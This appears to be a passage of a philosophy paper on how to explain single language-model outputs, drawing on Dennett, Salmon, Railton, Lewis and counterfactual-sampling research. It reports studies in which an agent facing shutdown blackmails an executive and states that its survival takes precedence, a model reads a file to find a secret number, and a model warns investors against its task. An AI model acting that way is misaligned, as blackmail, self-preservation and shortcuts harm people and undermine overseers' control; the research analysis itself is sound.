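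Harding and Sharadin therefore reverse the order that Cummins's argument suggests. In their procedure, evaluators collect many outputs, discard those where the model wasn't trying to do the task, and then calculate how often it succeeded in the rest. So evaluators must explain single outputs by the model's aims before they can measure its capacity, even if these explanations are minimal and based on how the model responds to variations of the prompt.

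Harding and Sharadin's account has trouble with a model that would never try. If post-training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible fix, which is to also require that the action be practically available to the model, and they suggest measuring this by how probable the relevant outputs are. What a model can do would then depend partly on what it is inclined to do.

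An evaluator might look for the mechanism behind an output instead of describing the model as trying to do something. Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands a task if it contains mechanisms that fit the task, it reliably uses them when they are needed, and those mechanisms control its output. Researchers can already check whether the 28 neurons were active when Llama did addition, but nobody has found the corresponding neurons for protecting investors. Until someone does, evaluators who want to know what the email was meant to achieve have to change the circumstances and see what the model does. On Daniel Dennett's view of desire, this is already a way to find out what the model wants.

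## Do beliefs and desires explain single acts or patterns of behaviour?

Daniel Dennett thought that having a desire consists in behaving in the right way across a range of circumstances. Most people would instead treat such behaviour as indirect evidence of a desire somewhere inside the system, for example when an evaluator varies the circumstances to find out what a model's warning was for. Dennett was already working on this idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which is about systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. His view is a form of interpretationism, on which a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as a whole. Like dispositionalism, it doesn't require the system to work in any particular way inside.

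### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett describes three stances we can take to predict what something will do, and *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) applies them to language models. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's present state. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built or evolved to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict that it will act rationally. If an animal is short of water and can see a pond, we expect it to go there, unless it has also seen a lion.

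In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives an example in which all three stances apply to the same thing. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule to every cell can predict the grid's whole future. Some groups of cells hold together, such as the glider, a five-cell shape that moves diagonally across the grid. People who know these shapes can predict a good deal without calculating cell by cell, although a stray cell may make their predictions wrong.

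Such shapes can make up a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. The computer would need around ten trillion cells and fill a screen three kilometres wide. It would look like a haze of dots to someone who did not know what it was, but someone who realised that it was playing chess could often predict what the dots would do next by working out White's best move. That prediction might be wrong, because the program might play badly, but it would save calculating trillions of cells over many thousands of ticks.

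### Bars under the noise

Dennett thinks the chess player's beliefs and desires are as real as centres of gravity, which physicists use all the time without expecting to find one as a physical object. To explain what makes a pattern real, he prints 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so the rows together make five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots.

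Sending someone the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. It takes fewer to say "five black bars" and then specify the exceptions. If the noise flips a proportion $p$ of the dots, the exceptions take about

$$900 \times \left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

bits on average, with the most efficient code.

| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
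| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. In his example of bars made of black and white dots, the bars are still a real pattern when a quarter of the dots are flipped at random. When half are flipped, the pattern is gone, because mentioning the bars no longer shortens the description. Saying what someone believes and wants is likewise a short description of much of their behaviour, and it can be a good description despite many exceptions.

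The philosopher Jerry Fodor held the stricter view that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, with less noise, among structures in the brain, much as the clean bars exist in the program that printed them. Dennett replies by producing similar bars another way. He starts with blurred clusters of black dots, repeatedly picks three dots in a column at random, and gives all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appear, although no step specifies a bar. In the same way, someone's behaviour might fit a neatly stated belief without any equally neat state in the brain.

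### Two black boxes

Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, tells a story about scientists who can explain every event in a system but miss the rule that connects them. A wire joins box A, which has two buttons, *a* and *b*, to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. In billions of trials, pressing *a* makes the red light flash and pressing *b* makes the green light flash, with about one exception in a billion. Each press sends a different sequence of 10,000 bits down the wire.

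The scientists open box B and find an ordinary computer. They can follow any sequence through it, step by step, until a light flashes, but they can't find anything that the "red" sequences have in common. If they change even one bit of a sequence, the amber light nearly always comes on. To predict which light a new sequence will produce, they have to work through everything the computer would do with it.

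Then the two programmers who built the boxes turn up. Each had spent years filling a computer with facts about the world. Button *a* makes box A send an English sentence that it holds true. Box B translates the sentence into its own code, checks it against its own store of facts and flashes red if it agrees. Button *b* makes box A send a sentence that it holds false. The amber light means that box B has received something other than a well-formed English sentence. Now anyone can make the red light flash by sending box B "Houses are bigger than peanuts". The rare exceptions occur because the two stores of facts differ slightly.

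In this story, parts and processes explain each single flash, and what the boxes hold true explains the general regularity. The dispute about the fundraising email usually reverses this, using beliefs to explain the single output and mechanisms to explain the general capacity. So preferring general explanations is not by itself a reason to give up beliefs and desires. The programmers' account is also a functional analysis of the kind Cummins recommends. It breaks the boxes' joint capacity into choosing a sentence, translating it and checking it, and describes these steps in terms of meaning and truth.

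Dennett accepts that some enormously complicated description of the bits would also pick out the red sequences. He doubts that it could replace the short description, and says the same is true of the sounds that English speakers hear as an "r". Some philosophers in his story object that the boxes only imitate belief. The programmers ask whether it would matter if the two of them had sat inside the boxes, following the same scheme.

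The story supports explanations by belief better than explanations by desire. To predict the lights, we need to know what box B believes, but adding that it wants to tell us doesn't help. The programmers also knew what they had built, so they could explain the lights with authority. Nobody who trained the model in the email experiment can explain its warnings with the same authority.

### What is left of the single act?

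An interpretationist who explains the warning by a wish to protect investors is placing it in a wider pattern, much as someone might explain that a dot is black because it lies in a black bar. The attribution is justified because it also predicts other behaviour, for example that the model would warn investors about a hidden debt, and would leave the draft alone if the investors already knew about the client.

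But a dot can lie in a black bar and be black by accident. Suppose noise recolours half of the dots, making each one black or white with equal chance. About a quarter of all the dots end up the wrong colour and another quarter get the right colour by luck, so about a third of the black dots in the black bars are black only by chance. Nobody can tell which ones by looking at the picture. Similarly, a warning could fit a model's general concern for investors even though something else produced it on this run.

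Sometimes a pattern has no single source. In chess, a discovered attack means moving one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it attacks. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a program which chooses moves by searching through possible continuations may often play discovered attacks without any component that represents them. An opponent is right to expect them, but "it likes discovered attacks" doesn't identify anything that produced a given move, because each such move comes from a separate search.

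Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person can be equally good overall and still differ over a single act. In his example, Brown and Jones both interpret Ella, and over the years both predict her behaviour well, though not perfectly. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat his failure as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that she would order steak. Dennett says there may be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. He grants that evidence from the last moments before her death would favour Brown, but using it would require an observer to give up the intentional stance and examine the details of what was happening inside her. This will not satisfy anyone who wants to know why Ella died, because the interpretations differ over the act that most needs explaining.

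Dennett denies that this makes beliefs causally idle. A sign saying "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning affects the crowd more than changing its colour does. We learn about causes in the ordinary scientific way, by varying what people believe and seeing what follows. This is a good reply about crowds, but it doesn't show why one particular man walked into the restaurant, since he may have been getting out of the rain.

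Another of Dennett's examples suggests what a belief can add when we explain a single act. In *The intentional stance*, Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict every movement of his fingers on the phone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But they miss something if they don't see that countless other movements, even another broker's, would have had the same effect on the market. Likewise, a complete trace of how the model produced the email would explain why the warning contained exactly these words. If the model wanted investors to know about the client, that desire explains why there would have been a warning, whatever its exact words.

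So the wider pattern can tell us something about this act. The attribution implies that this warning would still have appeared if the wording had been different, but not if investors had already known the facts. Those are claims about this output that someone reading the trace could easily miss. But an observer tests them on other runs, and this run may have been an exception.

### Marion Starlight

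Lederman and Mahowald base an argument for attributing intentions to language models on invented names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and died on the scaffold at the end of the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre.

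Some critics compare language models to libraries or photocopiers, which produce meaningful text only because people meant something by the text that went in. Lederman and Mahowald think this comparison still works for sentences that nobody has written before, because the words keep the meanings people gave them and training on intelligible text makes the model combine them intelligibly. But nobody had used "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited that reference from the training data. On standard theories, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it, so if the model had such an intention, that would explain how the name refers to Robespierre.

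They also consider whether a person could supply the intention. The prompt's writer may intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a random process had produced the same prompt. Readers' interpretation may not be enough to give the name its meaning either. If a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before wet days, people could learn about the weather from the croaks, but the frogs still wouldn't be speaking English.

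Lederman and Mahowald call this some evidence for attitudes, and that claim is about as strong as it should be. They have some sympathy for a critic who says that invented names only seem to refer. They also use intention mainly to explain a capacity, the ability to introduce names and keep using them correctly. It is harder to establish whether GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre when it wrote the name. If someone had rerun the model from just after the name, it might have described Danton instead.

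### The chat game

Frankish attributes many beliefs to language models but only one basic desire. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac, and it answered that he had married in Berdychiv, in what is now Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride had been, and which town Sally should visit to see where Balzac, her favourite author, married. The answers all fitted a wedding in Berdychiv. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted them without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married there. He admits that the model answered Paris in another trial.

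Yet Frankish sees no reason to think that a chatbot wants to inform or comfort anyone. Under the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and a language model has no needs. He compares it with a chess computer. We need only suppose that the computer wants to play chess, not that it enjoys winning. A language model, he proposes, wants to play the "chat game", in which a player receives text and must reply in a way that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear by the standards of human conversation. Any other desires it has serve this one. On this account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it believed that Balzac married there and that saying so was a good move in the game, not because it wanted to tell Frankish anything.

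Part of this proposal's appeal is its simplicity, but it does little to explain why one email came back with a warning and another without, since both can be reasonable replies to a request to polish a draft. To explain the difference, Frankish would need more specific desires, such as a desire to mention serious problems, and would have to say why these only serve the game.

Frankish also explains why it would be wrong to attribute so few desires to people. If we considered only what people say, we might interpret them as playing the chat game too, but their talk is part of a much larger body of behaviour that makes sense only if they want many things. Models that work as agents now have a larger body of behaviour as well. Kimi K2 Thinking took a shortcut through a task by reading a file to find the secret number, and a desire to converse well doesn't help to predict that. Frankish could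 widen the game to include tasks, but if it covered anything a model does, a desire to play it would no longer help us predict much.

### A guard under the White House

The intentional stance works best when beliefs stay the same as an observer changes the circumstances. Smith and colleagues found that a language model's apparent beliefs often change too. In one test scenario, the instructions tell a model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and that there has been a security breach. The president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro says yes, but as part of a scene in which it snaps to attention and adrenaline runs through its veins. This looks more like fiction than lying, since an actor who says something false on stage isn't trying to deceive anyone, but a benchmark for honesty would count it as a lie.

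When asked who would be most likely to write instructions like these, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher. When told to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. These prompts may themselves have led it to notice that the scenario was artificial, so its answers don't establish what it believed while playing the guard.

But when the instructions told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise without strong evidence or unusual prompting. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake.

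This makes it harder to test an explanation of the email. Suppose an evaluator adds a note saying that investors already know about the client, and the warning disappears. The model may have wanted to inform investors and believed, after reading the note, that it no longer needed to. Or it may have found the note contrived and begun to play along with a test. The evaluator can reword the note in several ways and check whether the warning still disappears, but that won't help if every version looks contrived.

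With a person, an observer can also compare what the person says with what they do. Smith and colleagues point out that this is impossible with a model that only converses, since everything it does is an utterance. If it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement expresses its belief. They therefore see some promise in studying models that act, for example by writing and running code, although there are more possible explanations for what a model does in those settings.

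### Who wanted to warn the investors?

If Gemini can be a guard in one conversation and Qwen in the next, it is unclear what has the beliefs. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described chatbots as playing characters, and argued that a model does not commit itself to one character at the start. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits them equally well. It had never settled on one, although a model could do so by writing down its choice in a private chain of thought.

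Marion Starlight may be a similar case. When the model produced the name, several revolutionaries may still have been possible, and the description that followed would then have narrowed them to one. An intention that forms partway through the text could guide the rest of it, but couldn't explain why the text began as it did.

The beliefs and desires might belong to the network. But the same network can serve thousands of conversations at once. If it held every belief that shows up in any of them, it would believe that it was Gemini and that it was Qwen, and would both want and not want to warn the investors. The Assistant character that Marks and colleagues describe is more consistent, and it helps explain why a model behaves similarly with different users. Yet a character may be too general to explain one email, because the same Assistant polishes the draft with a warning in one run and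 without one in another.

In the abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers argues that when people talk to a language model, they are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. Different computers may handle successive replies in one conversation, but *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which is one cart to the customer even if servers around the world maintain it. The lack of a body need not be an obstacle either. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that people have little difficulty with the idea of a mind without a body, and that many religions give such beings a central place.

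Chalmers says a system has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires if its behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. Predicting the next email does not require deciding this.

Treating each conversation as a separate believer removes the contradictions, but it appears to leave very little behaviour in which to find a pattern. One run on the email contains a few files, a draft and a reply, and other runs might seem to be evidence only about other believers.

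The reply is that these believers have a lot in common, since two runs on the same prompt share every weight and every word until they diverge. Until then, both would respond in the same way, or at least with the same probabilities, if told that investors already knew. Researchers can therefore learn what tendencies a run had at any point by copying the conversation up to there and continuing it in different ways, which they can't do with Ella. But anything that arises after the runs diverge, such as a plan in one run's chain of thought, belongs to that run alone, and researchers would have to copy that run from a later point to test it.

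### Falling apples and lookup tables

A common worry about interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs and desires too easily, since someone can always say that a falling apple wanted to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an explanation has to do well on three criteria taken together: its predictions must be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and be easy to work out. The explanation of the apple's fall fails because nobody can say when an apple wants to fall except by waiting for it to drop. Explaining a person's behaviour by a desire for coffee passes because we can use it to predict, for example, that they will stop wanting coffee after several cups and may want it again tomorrow.

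The same standard excludes ELIZA, an early chatbot that worked from stock responses. Even if it fooled someone for an hour, a description of its stock responses would predict its replies, including the foolish ones, better than attributing beliefs and desires to it would. Nobody has a comparably simple description of a modern language model. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and suppose that it believes this, we can easily predict that it will also describe Lu as teaching students and reading French. Calculating those predictions from its weights would be hopeless. If its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the supposition would stop being useful, and if all its answers were that inconsistent, interpretationists would say it had no beliefs.

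van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, add that we attribute mental states to one another on much the same grounds, since we can't observe them in other people either. The test is also stricter than it sounds, because it rewards only predictions. Dennett remarks that astrologers see elaborate patterns in events too, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them. Someone who thinks of a belief and a desire after reading each output, and never bets on the next one, is in the astrologers' position.

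This reply leaves a problem about rival explanations unsolved. For Lederman and Mahowald, whether a system has beliefs can depend on how well other explanations of its behaviour work. Explaining the network that adds modulo 113 requires no beliefs, because a few formulas predict everything it does. If researchers found equally simple formulas for a chatbot, it would be odd to say that their discovery had taken away its beliefs. Dennett's definition of a real pattern avoids this problem, because a pattern with a short description remains real even after someone finds a better description. But for the same reason, his definition would count more systems as having beliefs, and might readmit ELIZA.

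The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Its behaviour would pass any test an interpretationist could set, yet many people feel sure that it would believe nothing. Interpretationists can answer that no such machine could exist. Smith and colleagues note that a table of GPT-3's possible responses to every input would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real models have to compress what they learn. jacktlab, in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, points out that a small version of Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15,000 billion tokens, far too many to memorise, and argues that it must have found something closer to the meaning of the text. Block's machine is therefore a poor model of Llama, but it is still a problem for anyone who claims that behaviour determines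 what *any possible* system believes.

Dennett's safeguard, as Frankish explains it, is to attribute nothing richer than the predictions require. We may say that a thermostat wants to keep something at a certain level, but it has no beliefs about rooms or boilers, because it can't tell them from anything else. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, the simpler explanation is better. By this rule, we should not say that the model wanted to protect investors if "it tends to mention serious problems to whoever will read the text" predicts the same emails.

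Even a system with many beliefs and desires does some things that they don't explain. Lederman and Mahowald give shivering and slips of the tongue as human examples, and say that some of what models do likewise needs to be explained by their training. A critic could therefore accept everything interpretationists say about language models and still ask whether this particular warning was more like a decision or a slip.

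## Can one output drawn by chance be explained?

In the email experiment by Singh and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 warned investors in 65 per cent of runs, and the runs differed only in the random draws used in sampling. Someone who explains one warning by a belief and a desire, or by a trained capacity, has to say why the same belief, desire or capacity produced no warning in other runs. Philosophers of science had already faced this problem with radioactive atoms and with diseases that only some exposed people develop.

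### Must an explained event have been likely?

Hempel held that an explanation shows that an event was to be expected. If the law is only statistical, the facts cited must make the event highly probable. By this standard, the prompt at best weakly explains a warning that had a 65 per cent chance of appearing, and it does not explain a run that produced no warning.

Wesley Salmon (1971) rejects this standard. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does nearly everyone who doesn't, so the vitamin doesn't explain a recovery, however probable the recovery was. Nor does a low probability have to spoil an explanation. Paresis, a disease of the brain, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them, yet doctors explain a patient's paresis by the syphilis. For Salmon, a fact $C$ helps to explain why a member of a class $A$ has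 a property $B$ if it makes a difference to the probability of $B$:

$$P(B\mid A, C)\neq P(B\mid A).$$

The ethically troubling material in the company's files passes this test, because warnings fell to 35 per cent of runs when the researchers removed it.

Peter Railton (1978) holds that explaining a chance event requires describing the process that gave it its probability. A nucleus of uranium-238 has about two chances in a hundred trillion of decaying within the next hour. If a nucleus does decay, a physicist can derive that probability from the theory of how particles escape from a nucleus, and add that this nucleus did decay. For Railton this is a complete explanation, even though the event was so improbable.

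Language models fit Railton's account well. Railton calls a system lawfully indeterministic if the laws and its complete state at one time entail a probability distribution over its later states. In a language model, the weights correspond to the laws and the text so far to the state. Suppose the new paragraph in the email begins with "However", which had a probability of 0.2. Tracing the calculation would explain why the word had that probability, and the sampler then happened to pick it. Nobody can derive the 65 per cent in this way, because it is the sum of the probabilities of a vast number of possible texts, so researchers estimate it by counting runs.

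### Why a warning instead of silence?

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), says that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Together they may have made the crash inevitable, or only much more probable. Chance events have causes too, so we can explain them. But Lewis thinks that to explain why one thing happened instead of another, we must cite something in its history that would have been missing from the other's. When the outcome depends on a random draw, everything before the draw would have been the same either way.

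On this view, the legal review's description of mass surveillance explains why the model warned investors, but not why it warned them instead of staying silent. The same is true of a wish to protect investors, if the model had that wish in every run. The review does explain some other contrasts, such as why the model warned investors about the client rather than about the company's debts.

Some philosophers would reject even the first of these explanations. *Indeterministic Explanation* discusses the principle that whatever explains an event cannot also explain its absence. Salmon's account violates this principle because it uses the same facts and probabilities to explain both a warning and silence. Someone who finds that unacceptable can add that a fact explains an outcome only if it made the outcome more likely. The surveillance material then helps explain the warnings but not the silent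 runs, which it made less likely.

In *The Explanation of Chance Events* (1999), Philip Percival argues that even a chance event we can explain happens, in a sense, for no reason. This is easier to accept about uranium decay than about the email, because people who ask for the model's reason want to know what favoured a warning over silence. If the random draw decided between the two, the model may have had a reason to warn investors, but chance determined whether it acted on that reason.

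### How many warnings needed the material?

The drop in warnings from 65 to 35 per cent measures the effect of removing the troubling material. Someone looking at one email with a warning starts from the effect and asks whether the warning would have been missing without that material. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the probability of this the "probability of necessity" and show how far rates like these can determine it.

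Suppose there is a fact about how each run would have gone with the material and without it. Let $a$ be the share of runs that would have a warning either way, $b$ the share that would have one only with the material, $c$ only without it, and $d$ never. The observed rates require that

$$a+b=0.65,\qquad a+c=0.35,\qquad a+b+c+d=1.$$

Among runs that had the material and gave a warning, the share that needed the material is $b/(a+b)$, or $b/0.65$. Since $b=0.65-a$, this share is smallest when $a$ is as large as possible. But $a$ cannot exceed 0.35, so $b$ is at least 0.30, and the share is at least

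$$\frac{0.65-0.35}{0.65}\approx 0.46.$$

At the other extreme, $a$ is zero, and every warning depended on the material. Many ways of dividing 100 runs fit the same rates, and the table shows three of them.

| Warning either way | Only with the material | Only without it | Never | Warnings that needed the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 30 | 0 | 35 | 46% |
| 23 | 42 | 12 | 23 | 65% |
| 0 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% |

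This calculation assumes that nothing else affecting warnings varied with the material. The researchers chose which files each run received, which addresses most such concerns, but they might have removed something else important along with the troubling passages. The rates are also estimates from a limited number of runs.

One more assumption would narrow the range to a single figure. If removing the material never *causes* a warning, $c$ is zero and the share is exactly 46 per cent. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is often reasonable in medicine, since poisons rarely cure people, but it is doubtful here. In some runs the model refused the task entirely, and with milder files it might instead have sent the email with a short legal caveat. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) notes that exact answers typically depend on strong assumptions like this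 one.

Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a defendant responsible for a harm if exposure more than doubled its rate. An increase that large guarantees that the probability of necessity, the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, is above one half. The material multiplied the rate of warnings by 1.86, so a court using this rule would not attribute a given warning to it, even though every warning given with the material present may have depended on it.

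Even if we knew that exactly 30 of the 65 warnings needed the material, we could not tell from the rates which 30. Nisbett and Wilson likewise could not tell which shoppers the position of the stockings had influenced. The exception is when the rate falls to zero. When Singh and colleagues replaced the surveillance content with mundane material, the model never warned investors, so the same formula gives a minimum of 100 per cent. Each warning in the original runs therefore needed something in that content, but this doesn't show which part, or whether the model cared about the victims, the law or the investors.

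Knowing how a cause works can narrow the range, as *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) shows for several causal structures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the material affects the email only by making the model's reasoning more likely to bring up human rights, which it does in 70 per cent of runs with the material and 10 per cent without. Suppose also that the model warns investors in 80 per cent of runs where the reasoning brings up human rights and in 30 per cent of the others. These figures reproduce the warning rates of 65 per cent with the material and 35 per cent without. Removing the material can then affect the email only in runs where it changes the reasoning. If the random draws that produce the reasoning are independent of those that produce the email, at most 78 per cent of the warnings given with the material would not have occurred without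 it.

### The same draws again

Researchers can save the random numbers behind a language model's run and reuse them with a changed prompt, which they can't do with a person. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new random numbers, it may thank the user for asking. Either the new colour or the new numbers could have caused that difference. With the old numbers, the model says that purple is the colour of lavender.

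Their method gives every possible token $t$ a random number $u_t$ at each step, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. The program adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_t$ and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_t\,(\log p_t+u_t).$$

The sampling program uses random numbers to pick each token with exactly the probability the network gave it. To find out what the run would have produced from a different prompt, the program recomputes the probabilities and reuses the same random numbers.

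Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure that fades away and realises she has lost everyone she loved. When they changed her name to Maeve and reused the same random numbers, the story began with the same words but ended with the captain reuniting with a lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words. So the unhappy ending depended on the name Lyra, even though nothing about that name calls for an unhappy ending. Similarly, if the warning vanished when a researcher removed the surveillance material and reused the random numbers, the cause might be the material's content or merely that the prompt had changed. To find out which, the researcher would also have to try unrelated edits, such as renaming a file.

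Usually nobody has saved the random numbers used to generate a text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) infer random numbers that could have produced a finished text. They took sentences in which GPT2-XL had placed the Louvre in Paris, and asked what an edited version of the model, meant to place it in Rome, would have written instead. Of the new sentences, 54.6 per cent mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too, such as the museum's founding date.

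The answers also depend on how the program turns random numbers into tokens. If we treat the email as a single draw between a warning and silence, one program might pick a random number between 0 and 1 and give a warning whenever the number is below the probability of a warning, which is 0.65 with the material and 0.35 without it. A run that drew 0.2 would give a warning either way, but a run that drew 0.5 would give one only with the material. Of the warnings given with the material, 46 per cent needed it. Another program might assign the low numbers to whichever option is more probable. Numbers below 0.65 would then give a warning with the material and silence without it, so every warning given with the material needed it. Both programs give warnings at the same rates, with or without the material, so an experiment that only counts warnings could not distinguish them.

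Both teams prefer the Gumbel method partly because it has a property called counterfactual stability. Roughly, the original token stays unless the change makes some rival more likely relative to it. If the original token's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and its only rival's falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the model would still have picked it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such a method always gives the original token a higher probability in the imagined case than a fresh run would. For a single choice between a warning and silence, the Gumbel method gives 46 per cent, the lowest figure the rates allow.

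In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) objects to building in this preference. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely whatever the prompt. Counterfactual stability implies that with a different prompt it would certainly have picked the same number. Beckers thinks we should treat the draws as truly random, even though computers generate them by a fixed procedure. To find out what the model might have done with another prompt, we run it on that prompt. On this view, a run with a warning would have had a 65 per cent chance of silence without the material, and there is no further fact about what it would have done.

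Beckers also points out that a program may set its random numbers by the clock, so what the model would have written on another prompt could depend on the day. This is a strong reason not to treat rerunning the model with the same numbers as a test of its motives. If two companies ran the same network with different sampling programs and both got the same email, the test could find that the warning would not have appeared without the material at one company but would have at the other, even though the network's beliefs and desires, if it has any, would be the same at both. The method is still useful for comparing prompts with less random variation, at least until the texts differ in length. After that, a number that helped choose a word in one argument may help choose a word in a different argument.

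### Where a run turns

Researchers can also keep the beginning of one run and generate the rest again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this method to test whether reasons in a chain of thought affect what a model does. In their scenario, an AI agent facing shutdown discovers that an executive is having an affair, and sometimes blackmails him. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. For each sentence in a chain, they cut the chain just before that sentence and generated 100 new continuations.

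Removing a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may make the same point later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the point stayed out of the chain. They then compared the distribution of outcomes without the point, $p(A')$, with the distribution when the sentence was present, $p(A)$, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A')\,\|\,p(A)\big].$$

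The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same. For sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", it was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, changing the probability of a two-way outcome from 50 to 54 per cent gives a divergence of about 0.003. These sentences were also the easiest to remove. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle to threaten exposure, mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are mostly post hoc rationalisations.

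They have good evidence that writing those sentences did little to bring about the blackmail, but a wish to survive could still have done so. If such a wish shaped the plan without the model stating it, deleting the statement would change little. Clark's test failed for Clouseau in a similar way. To test the wish itself, researchers would have to change the situation, for example by removing the threat of shutdown.

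Resampling can also show how the chance of an outcome changed during a single run. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B résumés for a job in information technology, using prompts on which it recommended an interview in about 46 per cent of runs. They measured how much this rate changed after each sentence of reasoning. Remarks that a candidate had held more senior jobs made rejection more likely. This partly answers the question that Lewis thought chance events leave open. If one run describes the candidate as overqualified and another doesn't, that difference can help explain why the runs ended differently, although chance may have determined which run contained the remark. Likewise, if the model forms a plan to warn investors in only one run, that plan can explain why the runs differ, while a wish present in every run cannot.

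Some runs have no clear turning point. Macar and colleagues also collected reasoning that followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it. They put progressively longer opening portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. As these grew longer, the model became more likely to give the hinted answer, usually in small steps spread over the whole text. The hint had influenced many minor choices, including whether to reconsider, since the model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had seen the hint.

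The measured effect of changing a model's reasoning also depends on how researchers change it. Macar and colleagues wrote sentences by hand to discourage blackmail, but these had little effect on how often it happened. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, and some sentences eliminated blackmail. Earlier tests that inserted artificial mistakes into a chain of thought, as Lanham and colleagues did, may therefore have underestimated how much models rely on their reasoning.

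### Explaining an output to someone

Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) argue in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* that whether an explanation is good also depends on who hears it. Their definition builds on the idea that an explanation cites something without which the output would have been different, and also considers how strongly the listener already believed each fact it could cite. They argue that this makes language model outputs hard to explain well.

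Sampling makes a single output harder to explain. The model's weights and the random numbers used in sampling may determine every word of an email, but hardly anyone has beliefs about them that an explanation could build on or correct. Facts that people can understand, such as what the legal review said about the client, may only have changed how likely the model was to give a warning. An investor who has never seen the review learns something important from being told what it says. The engineer who wrote the prompt already knows that, and wants to know why this run gave a warning when the last one didn't. The most useful answer may be the point in the earlier run's reasoning where the model decided to leave disclosure to the company's management.

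## What does the inside of a model reveal about one output?

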